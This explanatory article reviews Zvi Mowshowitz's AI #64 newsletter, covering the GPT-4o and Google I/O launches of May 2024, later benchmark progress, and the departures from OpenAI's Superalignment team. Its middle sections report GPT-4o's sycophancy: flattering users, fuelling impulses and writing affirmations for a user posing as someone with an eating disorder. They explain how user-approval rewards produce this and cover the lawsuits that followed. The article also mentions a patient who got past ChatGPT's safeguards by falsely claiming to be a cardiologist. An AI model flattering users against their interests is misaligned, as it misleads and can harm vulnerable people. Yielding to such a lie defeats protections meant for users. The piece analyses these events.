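# "AI #64: Feel the Mundane Utility": Zvi Mowshowitz on GPT-4o, Google I/O and the OpenAI departures of May 2024

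## What is AI #64, and what had OpenAI and Google just announced?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes a long weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence under the handle thezvi. Each issue groups the week's news, papers, podcasts and social media arguments under recurring headings, and Mowshowitz comments on each item, often quoting at length. He once worked at the trading firm Jane Street, and in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he said his interest in AI went back "decades". *AI #64: Feel the Mundane Utility* came out on Thursday 16 May 2024, counting in weeks from issue #61, which a link under *AI #62* dates to 25 April.

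Mundane utility is Mowshowitz's phrase for the everyday practical usefulness of AI. He distinguishes it from progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. AGI matters to him above all because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. His title plays on "feel the AGI", a slogan of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

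On Monday 13 May OpenAI presented a new model, GPT-4o. On Tuesday Google opened I/O, its annual developer conference. By Thursday Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike had left OpenAI. Until that week, the leading models had been OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three were roughly at the level OpenAI had reached with GPT-4 fourteen months earlier, and Mowshowitz had been switching between the companies' chatbots.

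### How GPT-4o worked

People could already talk to ChatGPT before that Monday, but it used three models in sequence. The first turned speech into text, a language model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) wrote an answer, and a third model turned the answer into speech. This was slow, with average waits of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024).

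It also lost information at the first step, because a transcript holds only words. If a user muttered "great, thanks" in a flat voice while a baby cried in the next room, GPT-4 received only the two words, without the tone or background noise. It also could not tell one speaker from another. GPT-4 replied only in text too, so it could not add laughter, singing or emotion to the speech.

GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") replaced the relay with one natively multimodal model, a single neural network that OpenAI trained to take in and produce text, sound and images. Without handovers between models, the average response time fell to 320 milliseconds, about a seventeenth of the wait with GPT-4 and close to the pace of human conversation. In *Hello GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) thought the delay was short enough for the model to interpret live between two people speaking different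 languages. Users could also interrupt it mid-sentence, which makes little sense with a system that takes five seconds to reply.

The improvement was much smaller on written tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text, reasoning and code, and beat earlier models on other languages, audio and images. Willison saw no huge leap in "intelligence". In a later companion post, Mowshowitz judged the scores an improvement, though not a large one. GPT-4o scored below GPT-4 on DROP, a reading comprehension test, but he suspected that GPT-4's score was the anomaly. GPT-4o did far better on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between two anonymous answers, than on these tests.

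### What it cost, and who could use it

Developers pay for language models by the token, a fragment of text that in English is usually a little shorter than a word. Willison recorded GPT-4o's launch price as $5 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. OpenAI described this as half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, which puts the older model at $10 and $30. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the light model that Google announced the next day, Mowshowitz's companion post gives $0.35 and $0.53, for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Take a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, something like a fifteen-page report and a summary of a page and a half:

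| Model | Input price (per million) | Output price (per million) | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | $10.00 | $30.00 | $0.10 + $0.03 = 13 cents |
| GPT-4o | $5.00 | $15.00 | $0.05 + $0.015 = 6.5 cents |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.35 | $0.53 | $0.0035 + $0.0005 = 0.4 cents |

Flash is sixteen times cheaper than GPT-4o here, but Google built it as a smaller model for bulk work, so a fairer comparison is with Anthropic's small model, Claude 3 Haiku, at $0.25 and $1.25. Mowshowitz estimated that Flash would be roughly 10% cheaper than Haiku in typical use. On the request above, however, Haiku costs slightly less (0.375 cents), because its input price is lower and the input is long. Flash is cheaper only when the prompt is less than about seven times as long as the answer.

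For some languages, GPT-4o cut costs by well over half, because OpenAI had also changed the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and roughly doubled its vocabulary to 200,000. In OpenAI's example, a short greeting in Gujarati went from 145 tokens to 33, while the English version went from 27 to 24. Since the price per token had also halved, the input cost of the Gujarati greeting fell almost ninefold.

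OpenAI also began offering GPT-4o to free users, with message limits up to five times higher for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Free users had mostly had GPT-3.5 until then, and Willison pointed out that OpenAI had never before directly given them its best model. Mowshowitz expected this to change public perceptions of AI a good deal.

The model released that day, however, took in text and images and produced only text. OpenAI did not yet release the new voice and image generation that had filled the demonstrations. It said that audio brought novel risks and that it needed weeks or months of work on infrastructure, usability and safety. It promised Plus subscribers an early version of the voice mode "in the coming weeks".

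The gap confused people because the ChatGPT app showed the label "4o" next to a headphone icon that started a spoken conversation. That conversation still used the old relay of separate models, with GPT-4o in the middle. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, explained that Whisper transcribed the speech, tts-1 read out the reply, and a separate image generator, DALL-E 3, made the pictures. On 16 May, the day of Mowshowitz's issue, OpenAI added a notice to the iPhone app to tell users that the new voice mode was still to come.

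### What Google announced

Google's conference covered many products rather than centring on one. The chief executive set out the main announcements in a keynote, *Google I/O 2024* (Pichai, 2024), and the company then published a list of a hundred, *100 things we announced at I/O 2024* (McHugh-Johnson, 2024). Seven of them are relevant here.

- Gemini 1.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper relative of Gemini 1.5 Pro, went into public preview at once.
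- Gemini 1.5 Pro got a context window of 2 million tokens, for developers on a waiting list. The context window is the amount of material a model can take in at one time. Half as much, the 1 million tokens that paying users of the Gemini app now had, was enough for a PDF of 1,500 pages.
- Project Astra was a prototype of a "universal" assistant that watches through a phone's camera and talks about what it sees. In the video that Jones (2024), in *Google unveils Project Astra chatbot tech and brings ‘AI overview’ to search*, described, a user asked it which neighbourhood she was in and where she had left her glasses. Google promised the technology for the Gemini app later in 2024.
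- AI Overviews, summaries that a Gemini model writes at the top of Google's search results, would reach everyone in the United States that week.
- Veo generated video at 1080p resolution in clips that could run beyond a minute. Would-be users joined a waiting list.
- Imagen 3, a new image generator with better rendering of text, went to selected testers.
- Trillium was the sixth generation of Google's own AI chip, with 4.7 times the peak computing performance of the previous version, the TPU v5e. Cloud customers would get it in late 2024.

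So most of Google's list was also a promise.

### When the promises came true

OpenAI had said in May that the voice mode would arrive in "the coming weeks", and it aimed to start in late June. It postponed the start by about a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI finally brings humanlike ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*. A first group of testers got it at the end of July. On 24 September, four months after the announcement, OpenAI began opening it to all Plus and Team subscribers, though not yet in the European Union, the United Kingdom and a few neighbouring countries, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* reported.

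Image generation took longer still. OpenAI released it on 25 March 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025). Willison (2025), in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, remarked that this was more than ten months after the first examples and that Google's Gemini had offered the feature first. OpenAI didn't move ChatGPT's voice mode to a newer model until July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, described the model it replaced as dating from the GPT-4o era.

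Google's record was similarly mixed. It opened the 2-million-token window to all developers in June 2024, launched spoken conversation with Gemini in August, and made Trillium generally available in December, as promised. Astra had impressed people with an assistant that looks through the camera while it talks, but that feature did not start to reach Gemini app users until the spring of 2025.

Google launched AI Overviews on schedule, and within days American users were sharing screenshots in which Google advised them to mix glue into pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick, and to eat a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit and the rock advice from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The system had found pages that matched an unusual question and summarised them as if they were serious. At the end of May, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, admitted the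 errors, said that many other screenshots in circulation were fake, and announced limits on the use of satire and forum posts. Mowshowitz had complained about Google's plans for search before any of this, but for a different reason. He thought a question with ten parts belonged in a chatbot, and he wanted to keep his ordinary search.

### Who had won the week?

In AI #64, Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI had won the round of hype by a wide margin because it had released a new model that people could use. He made ChatGPT his default again for its price and speed, and kept Gemini for very long documents.

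Mowshowitz was less sure in his companion post, "GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day", where he wrote that it was "not clear to me, at all" who would turn out to have won. He thought Google had presented its news badly but had announced a new version of nearly everything it made, plausibly including most of what OpenAI had shown. The only advantages he listed for OpenAI were GPT-4o's speed and quality, a better voice, and an earlier date for the new features. He ruled out live translation and tutoring because a working Astra could do both. He also noted that neither company had made its best model much smarter.

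Much of Mowshowitz's doubt concerned the demonstrations. Google had partly faked some of its earlier Gemini videos, and this time it stated up front that it had filmed Astra in real time. Mowshowitz accepted that but could not tell how many questions Google had tried beforehand, and he noticed that Astra's instructions for an espresso machine seemed to leave out moving the cup under the spout. He also found OpenAI's clips unimpressive if these were the best ones. He trusted GPT-4o's cheap and fast text, which he could already use, and classed the rest, from both companies, as "sand". The months of delay that followed suggest that this was the right way to sort the week's news, although the one Google product that everybody could use immediately was unreliable and told people to eat rocks.

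### What the issue itself contains

All of that went into the companion post. The issue itself rounds up the other news, starting with everyday uses of AI. Alaska Airlines was using AI to plan flight paths, and an article credited the software with saving 41,000 minutes of flying and half a billion gallons of fuel in 2023. The correct fuel figure was half a million gallons, worth a million dollars or two at a few dollars a gallon. Mowshowitz suspected a misprint but still concluded that a few such wins could repay the enormous cost of developing AI, since even small improvements are often worth billions. This example does not support that conclusion, though others might.

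One paper's title claimed that people could not distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test, in which a judge chats with an unseen partner and guesses whether it is a machine. Judges did take GPT-4 for a human about half the time, but Mowshowitz pointed out that they recognised real humans as human well over half the time, so they could tell the two apart to some degree. He found it stranger that GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, did about as well as GPT-4. He guessed that the simple questions and very short answers gave the better model no chance to do better. He also passed on a second-hand story of a heart patient who got ChatGPT to read his ECG by claiming to be a cardiologist, and whose doctor gave him the same reading. One case is little evidence of accuracy, but Mowshowitz was struck by how feeble a lie got past the safeguards.

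His discussion of AI companions drew on an article by the journalist Kevin Roose, who had spent most of a month with 18 artificial friends on six apps and found the experience hollow. Mowshowitz agreed, and blamed the business model as well as the technology. He compared the apps to free mobile games that depend on a few addicted big spenders. The companies, he argued, keep the free version poor and spend little on computing, while the makers of the best models stay out of the market. He expected the products to get much better within about a year, especially if Meta released the largest version of its Llama 3 model for anyone to download. He was not alarmed by a report on teenagers attached to Character.ai's chatbots, and wrote that television had "all these same problems but worse".

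Mowshowitz saw AI spreading quickly in job applications. One service, Sonara, charged $80 a month to find vacancies and apply to as many as 370 in the customer's name, or about 22 cents an application. Recruiters on the hiring platform Greenhouse each had nearly 400 applications to review in January, 71% more than a year before. One employer received about 3,000 for a single post and believed that AI had written half. Mowshowitz took this calmly, reasoning that if AI writes half the applications, the total has at most doubled, and an employer can manage that with little or no filtering. Ten or a hundred times as many would be harder to handle. Because some applicants use ChatGPT on sample tasks, he would set them work they would actually do in the job and accept it if they did it with AI.

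Much of the second half covers lobbying by large technology companies, proposals for regulating AI, and the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models. Near the end, Mowshowitz turns to a technical paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They propose to equip an AI system with a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system will satisfy that statement. Mowshowitz was "deeply skeptical" that anyone could get meaningful guarantees this way, though he allowed that developers might give reasonable assurance about how dangerous a particular model is. He could imagine a provably safe aeroplane or even a provably safe medicine, but he thought safe AI was "a different kind of impossible", a claim he mostly asserted rather than argued for. One reader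 asked whether he meant the same thing by "safe" in both cases, since nobody expects an aeroplane to be safe against every misuse and in conditions its designers never planned for.

Mowshowitz said he would cover the two product launches later, along with the departures of Sutskever and Leike, a report on AI from a group of senators around Chuck Schumer, and a podcast interview with John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. A week later, *AI #65* listed his published posts on the launches, the interview and the departures ("OpenAI: Exodus"). The Schumer report took him another week. He had also written an essay on OpenAI's model spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. He was holding it back for final edits and an update on GPT-4o, but mostly so that people, especially those at OpenAI, would have time to read it.

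## Was this progress useful without being dangerous, as the post argued?

Mowshowitz explains the title of AI #64 near the end. He wrote that a person who feels the AGI and is "jubilant but not terrified" displays "the ultimate missing mood". He meant an emotion that anyone who really held a belief would have, so that its absence suggests they haven't thought the belief through. In his view, AGI could bring enormous benefits and could also kill everybody, so someone who grasps that should be both excited and frightened.

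His main target was effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. He wrote that for a few months its members had treated their lack of fear as a virtue, and he was glad that this had mostly faded. He counted terror without excitement as a missing mood too, but thought it rarer than excitement without terror, since every major figure he had met who worried about AI was also deeply excited about it. This is a weak argument about AI, because having both feelings doesn't show that someone has the odds right, and lacking one doesn't show that they have them wrong.

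Mowshowitz wrote that he felt "the mundane utility" that week and did not feel the AGI at all. He welcomed this because he thought Google and OpenAI had made AI more useful without making it much smarter. Such progress was "mostly orthogonal to the path to AGI", meaning that it brought AGI hardly any closer, so it improved people's lives while adding little existential risk. He argued that it might even help with the risk, because people who are better off, think better and appreciate what is coming will probably act more wisely, and that even if they don't, they will at least have had the benefits.

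"Orthogonal" is open to objection whatever the results, though the qualifier "mostly" leaves room for large exceptions. Cheaper models attract users, who bring in money and data that a company can put into its next model. Mowshowitz partly conceded this in his companion post on the launches, noting that free access gets OpenAI more data. He also quoted James Miller, who took the falling costs as a sign that "the singularity is a bit closer". Products also compete with safety research for a company's attention, which was Leike's complaint about "shiny products" when he left.

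### Had AI hit a wall?

If GPT-4o was not much smarter, that could also be a bad sign for the whole field. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, immediately took it as one. He argued that GPT-4o was not very different from GPT-4 Turbo, which was not hugely different from GPT-4, and that OpenAI would have shown GPT-5 if it had it. He presumed that the company had turned to new features because it did not know how to make the next big jump. He saw each day without a GPT-5-level model from anyone as evidence of "a phase of diminishing returns".

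Mowshowitz agreed that each day without such a model is some evidence that it is hard to make, but he disputed how strong that evidence was. Only 14 months had passed since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. He would change his view very little before about 18 months (September 2024) and a lot at 24 months (March 2025). At three years (March 2026) he would presume "a serious issue of some kind". He added that GPT-5 might exist without being on sale. OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for months, and a stronger model would need at least as much testing. The stronger model would also be slow and expensive to run, take computing power away from GPT-4o, and give competitors answers to train their own models on.

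One can now check what both men said against the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores below come from Epoch AI's table of models, except the last, which comes from its newsletter of 11 November 2026.

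| Model | Release | Months after GPT-4 | Score | Share of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 | 126.2 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 | 128.8 | 11% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 18 | 136.6 | 44% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 21 | 142.7 | 69% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 25 | 147.1 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | 150.0 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 44 | 174 | 201% |

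GPT-4o scored 2.6 points higher than GPT-4, less than the margin of error on either score, so Mowshowitz was right that the model was not much smarter. Marcus was also right that the frontier had been flat. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, and no later model has kept it for much more than three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

Marcus was wrong to expect the flat stretch to continue. On 12 September 2024, two days before Mowshowitz's 18 months were up, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. At 6 points a year, a model with GPT-5's score would have arrived in late 2027, three and a half years after GPT-4o. Marcus had therefore identified a real limit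 on the kind of model that existed when he wrote, but the companies found another way to improve. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024, a month before Marcus wrote.

Mowshowitz's timetable was less accurate than his general outlook. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, within the three years but five months after the point when he had promised to change his view substantially. Anyone who followed the rule literally would have become much more pessimistic in March 2025, when the best models had already covered more than two thirds of the distance and o3 was a month away. The rule was based only on the number of months to a single milestone and didn't account for how fast the models were approaching it.

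GPT-5 struck many people as a modest step. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford found small, incremental gains almost exactly on the existing trend line. Epoch AI saw dramatic improvements over GPT-4, as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both descriptions fit the scores, since GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4 but only 3 above o3, released four months earlier. It took another 15 months for models to gain the next 24 points. Even so, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

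All this supports the first step of Mowshowitz's argument. The big advance in capability came from reasoning models, and the speed, price and voice he praised in May were a different kind of improvement. But the pause he enjoyed lasted only four months.

### A suspiciously good score

The claim that this progress was harmless comes from the companion post. Mowshowitz reasoned there that GPT-4o was mostly a gain in usability, so the chance of a catastrophe seemed minimal, and he was "mostly not worried about GPT-4o". But he was also suspicious of the gap between its Chatbot Arena score and its benchmarks.

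He estimated that GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo in the Arena was about as large as Claude 3 Opus's lead over the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. On Epoch's index, Opus leads Sonnet by 6.7 points but GPT-4o leads GPT-4 Turbo by only 1.2, so Arena voters were evidently rewarding something that benchmarks do not measure.

William Fedus of OpenAI pointed out that easy questions in the Arena can hide how much better a model is. When two models both answer correctly, or the voter can't tell which is right, the vote comes down to style. A model can then win votes on style alone, and Mowshowitz suspected that this was happening. If OpenAI had tuned GPT-4o on simple like-or-dislike feedback from users, the model would "seem stronger than it is", and it might be telling people what they wanted to hear.

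Mowshowitz had some evidence that the tuning had drawbacks. One developer reported that GPT-4 Turbo passed all 50 runs of a test prompt while GPT-4o failed about 35. GPT-4o also made mistakes on altered riddles. In the original version of a well-known riddle, a surgeon says "he's my son" of an injured boy whose father is elsewhere, and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. GPT-4o gave that answer even when the question stated that the surgeon was the father. Mowshowitz also couldn't stand the model's manner. He found it absurd that GPT-4o praised a student who mumbled through a simple problem in OpenAI's demonstration of mathematics tutoring. He presumed that OpenAI had kept this personality largely because people preferred it and it scored better in the Arena.

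### How user approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the cost of truth or their interests. A company can train it into a model without intending to. The steps are clear from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

1. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text, and trains it on examples of ideal answers.
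2. The model then writes its own answers to a large number of prompts.
3. Several reward signals rate each answer. They cover, among other things, whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
4. OpenAI adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The outcome depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and a candid answer would score 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one would score 0.5 and 0.9 (the numbers are invented). If quality makes up 80% of the reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer gains the advantage once approval makes up more than about 43% of the reward. This can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model,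 and training repeats the comparison so often that even a small advantage can change the model's manner everywhere.

OpenAI's account of April 2025 is close to this. It had combined several changes to GPT-4o in one update, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' votes had probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

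Besides complimenting users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for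 sycophancy in future and to treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

Mowshowitz called the decision to release "close to a five alarm fire". He also noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop using like-or-dislike votes as a reward.

The episode bears out the mechanism he had suspected a year earlier, though it is less certain that this mechanism was already at work in the model he tried in May 2024. OpenAI described the thumbs signal as new in the April update, but it also wrote in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it routinely uses such votes to teach its models. OpenAI also admitted that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

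### Users who would not let go

OpenAI withdrew the April version within days, but many people were also attached to other versions of GPT-4o. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying subscribers after an outcry. Some users had grown attached to a model known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI said it brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

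On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and that it had built more warmth and a choice of tones into newer models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the retirement took effect on 13 February, although developers could still use the model in their own software. The percentage is small partly because most people could no longer choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that would be half a million people.

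OpenAI was in an awkward position because the users who protested wanted the same quality that had made the model hard to trust. The company responded by offering warmth as a setting in the model's successors. That may be a reasonable compromise, since a friendly tone is different from false agreement. But the original problem arose because users' votes do not distinguish between the two.

### The lawsuits

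Families had begun to sue by then. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued for negligence and wrongful death. According to Asianet Newsable, they alleged that he had discussed his plan at length with ChatGPT. More suits followed, some concerning GPT-4o more directly than others.

Seven complaints filed in California on 6 November 2025 specifically concern GPT-4o. The plaintiffs acted for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. *Remember Who Did What*, a Japanese list of cases, reports, citing the Associated Press, that they alleged OpenAI released the model early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. If they can prove it, the fault dates from the launch Mowshowitz was reviewing. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was studying the filings. A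 San Francisco court now handles many of the California suits together, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, says its claims there concern "GPT-4o's design and deployment".

Other complaints are about ChatGPT in general. On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, chiefly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not. The states cite the sycophancy of "some of OpenAI's models" and their imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company works to make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their other complaints include dangerous medical advice, the collection of children's data and autonomous agents that commit computer crimes, none of which depends on GPT-4o.

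Tech Justice Law announced three more private suits that week. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT, and the other two concern adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. In the announcement, the lawyers blame ChatGPT without saying which model each person used, though they expect the cases to join the San Francisco proceeding.

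OpenAI replied to the states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The states' claims are still allegations, and a court would also have to decide what caused a particular death, which is hard to establish when the person may have been in distress for other reasons.

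### Was Mowshowitz wrong not to worry?

Mowshowitz was "mostly not worried" about catastrophic and existential risk, and he was right, since GPT-4o caused no harm of that kind. OpenAI had rated none of the model's dangers above "medium" and had asked more than 70 outside experts to look for weaknesses. Mowshowitz also thought that a model able to read faces and tones of voice might become much more persuasive, a lesser risk that he put among the problems to deal with "when it happens".

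GPT-4o also changed after Mowshowitz wrote about it. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, and the worst version was in use for only a few days. OpenAI also said it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had a year before. A reviewer in May 2024 could hardly have tested for that.

This defence has limits, because he did notice the flattery at launch. He treated it as an irritation that custom instructions might fix, while predicting that "the vast majority of people will never use them". Both views were reasonable, but together they meant that most users would get the flattering model, and he underrated the harm this would do.

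This harm also works against the last step of his argument, the hope that useful AI would leave people better able to think and so wiser about what is coming. An assistant that agrees too readily with its users makes that less likely, and the problem was not limited to GPT-4o or OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic ran a classifier over conversations in which people had asked its model Claude for guidance. Willison reported that it found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, subjects on which users have few ways to check the answer.

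## Why did Sutskever and Leike leave OpenAI, and what became of the Superalignment team?

The Superalignment team, which Sutskever and Leike led, was ten months old when they resigned. OpenAI had announced it on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, warning that AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. The company admitted it did not know how to control such a system. Its existing methods relied on people to supervise the model, and people cannot reliably supervise something much smarter than they are. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured as of July 2023.

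The Superalignment team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on an enormous scale. Other AI systems would help people evaluate work that was too hard for them to check alone. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its tests could detect them. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz welcomed "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" but was deeply sceptical of the plan, because he didn't see how it made the hard parts any easier.

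### From 14 to 20 May

Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May that he was leaving after almost a decade. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", and that he was moving to a project that meant a great deal to him personally. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called him a dear friend and named Jakub Pachocki the new chief scientist. Leike's announcement the next day was just "I resigned", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Mowshowitz called the news "a terrible sign" in AI #64, published that Thursday.

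On Friday, four days after the GPT-4o launch, Leike explained why he had left in a series of posts. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", and the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He thought the company should put far more effort into preparing for its next models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. His team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by telling his former colleagues to "learn to feel the AGI", the slogan behind the title of Mowshowitz's issue, and to act with the gravity their work required.

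News that OpenAI had dissolved the team came out the same day. OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other groups, and John Schulman took over responsibility for the safety of future AGI without a dedicated team. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research, a change that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the reorganisation may have contributed to Leike's resignation as well as resulted from it.

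Altman first replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". On Saturday he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer answer. They wrote that the company had warned the world about AGI, had laid the foundations for releasing models safely, and would delay releases if safety required it. They did not mention the 20% or the team they had just closed. Mowshowitz asked GPT-4o to list the new information in the statement, checked each item against OpenAI's earlier publications, and found nothing new. He published all this on Monday 20 May in his companion post, "OpenAI: Exodus".

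### Why they left

The two men probably left for different reasons. Sutskever's position had been untenable for months. In November 2023, he and three other directors dismissed Altman, but staff rebelled and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever said he regretted his part and left the board. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said he never returned to work after that and had no role in running the Superalignment team, though other reports had him leading it remotely.

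Sutskever gave another reason under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, he said, "Ultimately, I had a big new vision," which seemed to him better suited to a new company. This fits his farewell message. It also fits the board crisis, since someone who has tried and failed to remove the chief executive has good reason to pursue a new idea elsewhere.

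Leike publicly gave several reasons for leaving. One was that his team was sometimes short of compute, and he said the research was getting "harder and harder" to do. The summary at the top of "OpenAI: Exodus" also attributes to him the charge that OpenAI broke its 20% compute promise, but that charge isn't in the posts Mowshowitz reproduces further down.

The charge came from anonymous sources. One member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. A day after Mowshowitz's post, Kahn reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team got far less than 20% in the quarterly budgets and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Five said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, when the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage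 had existed from the start, in which case the crisis can't fully explain it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it had promised. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise by May 2024. The announcement had also dedicated the compute to the problem rather than to the new team alone, which was the "chief" bet among several. But OpenAI refused small requests and then closed the team after ten months, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deliver the compute later.

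Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the AI companies' safety commitments, questioned whether the promise had ever been large. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's compute was growing exponentially. If the total doubled every year (an invented rate), the promised amount would be 10% of it after one year and 1.25% after four. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) noted Leike's argument that 20% was "not a small amount". Both could be right, since the promise was large when OpenAI made it but would become a smaller share of the company's compute. If anything, this makes the reported refusals look worse, because the promise was getting easier to keep.

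Vox, the news site, offered a simpler explanation, that safety-minded staff had lost faith in Altman. Its main source, again anonymous, described "trust collapsing bit by bit". Leike's posts criticized the leadership but never mentioned Altman. Testimony in the Musk case later supported Vox's explanation. Sutskever confirmed that he had written to the independent directors in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Much of Sutskever's material had come from Murati, so the two accounts are not independent, but they do show that two of the company's most senior people distrusted Altman before the Superalignment team fell apart.

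### Was the team's approach any good?

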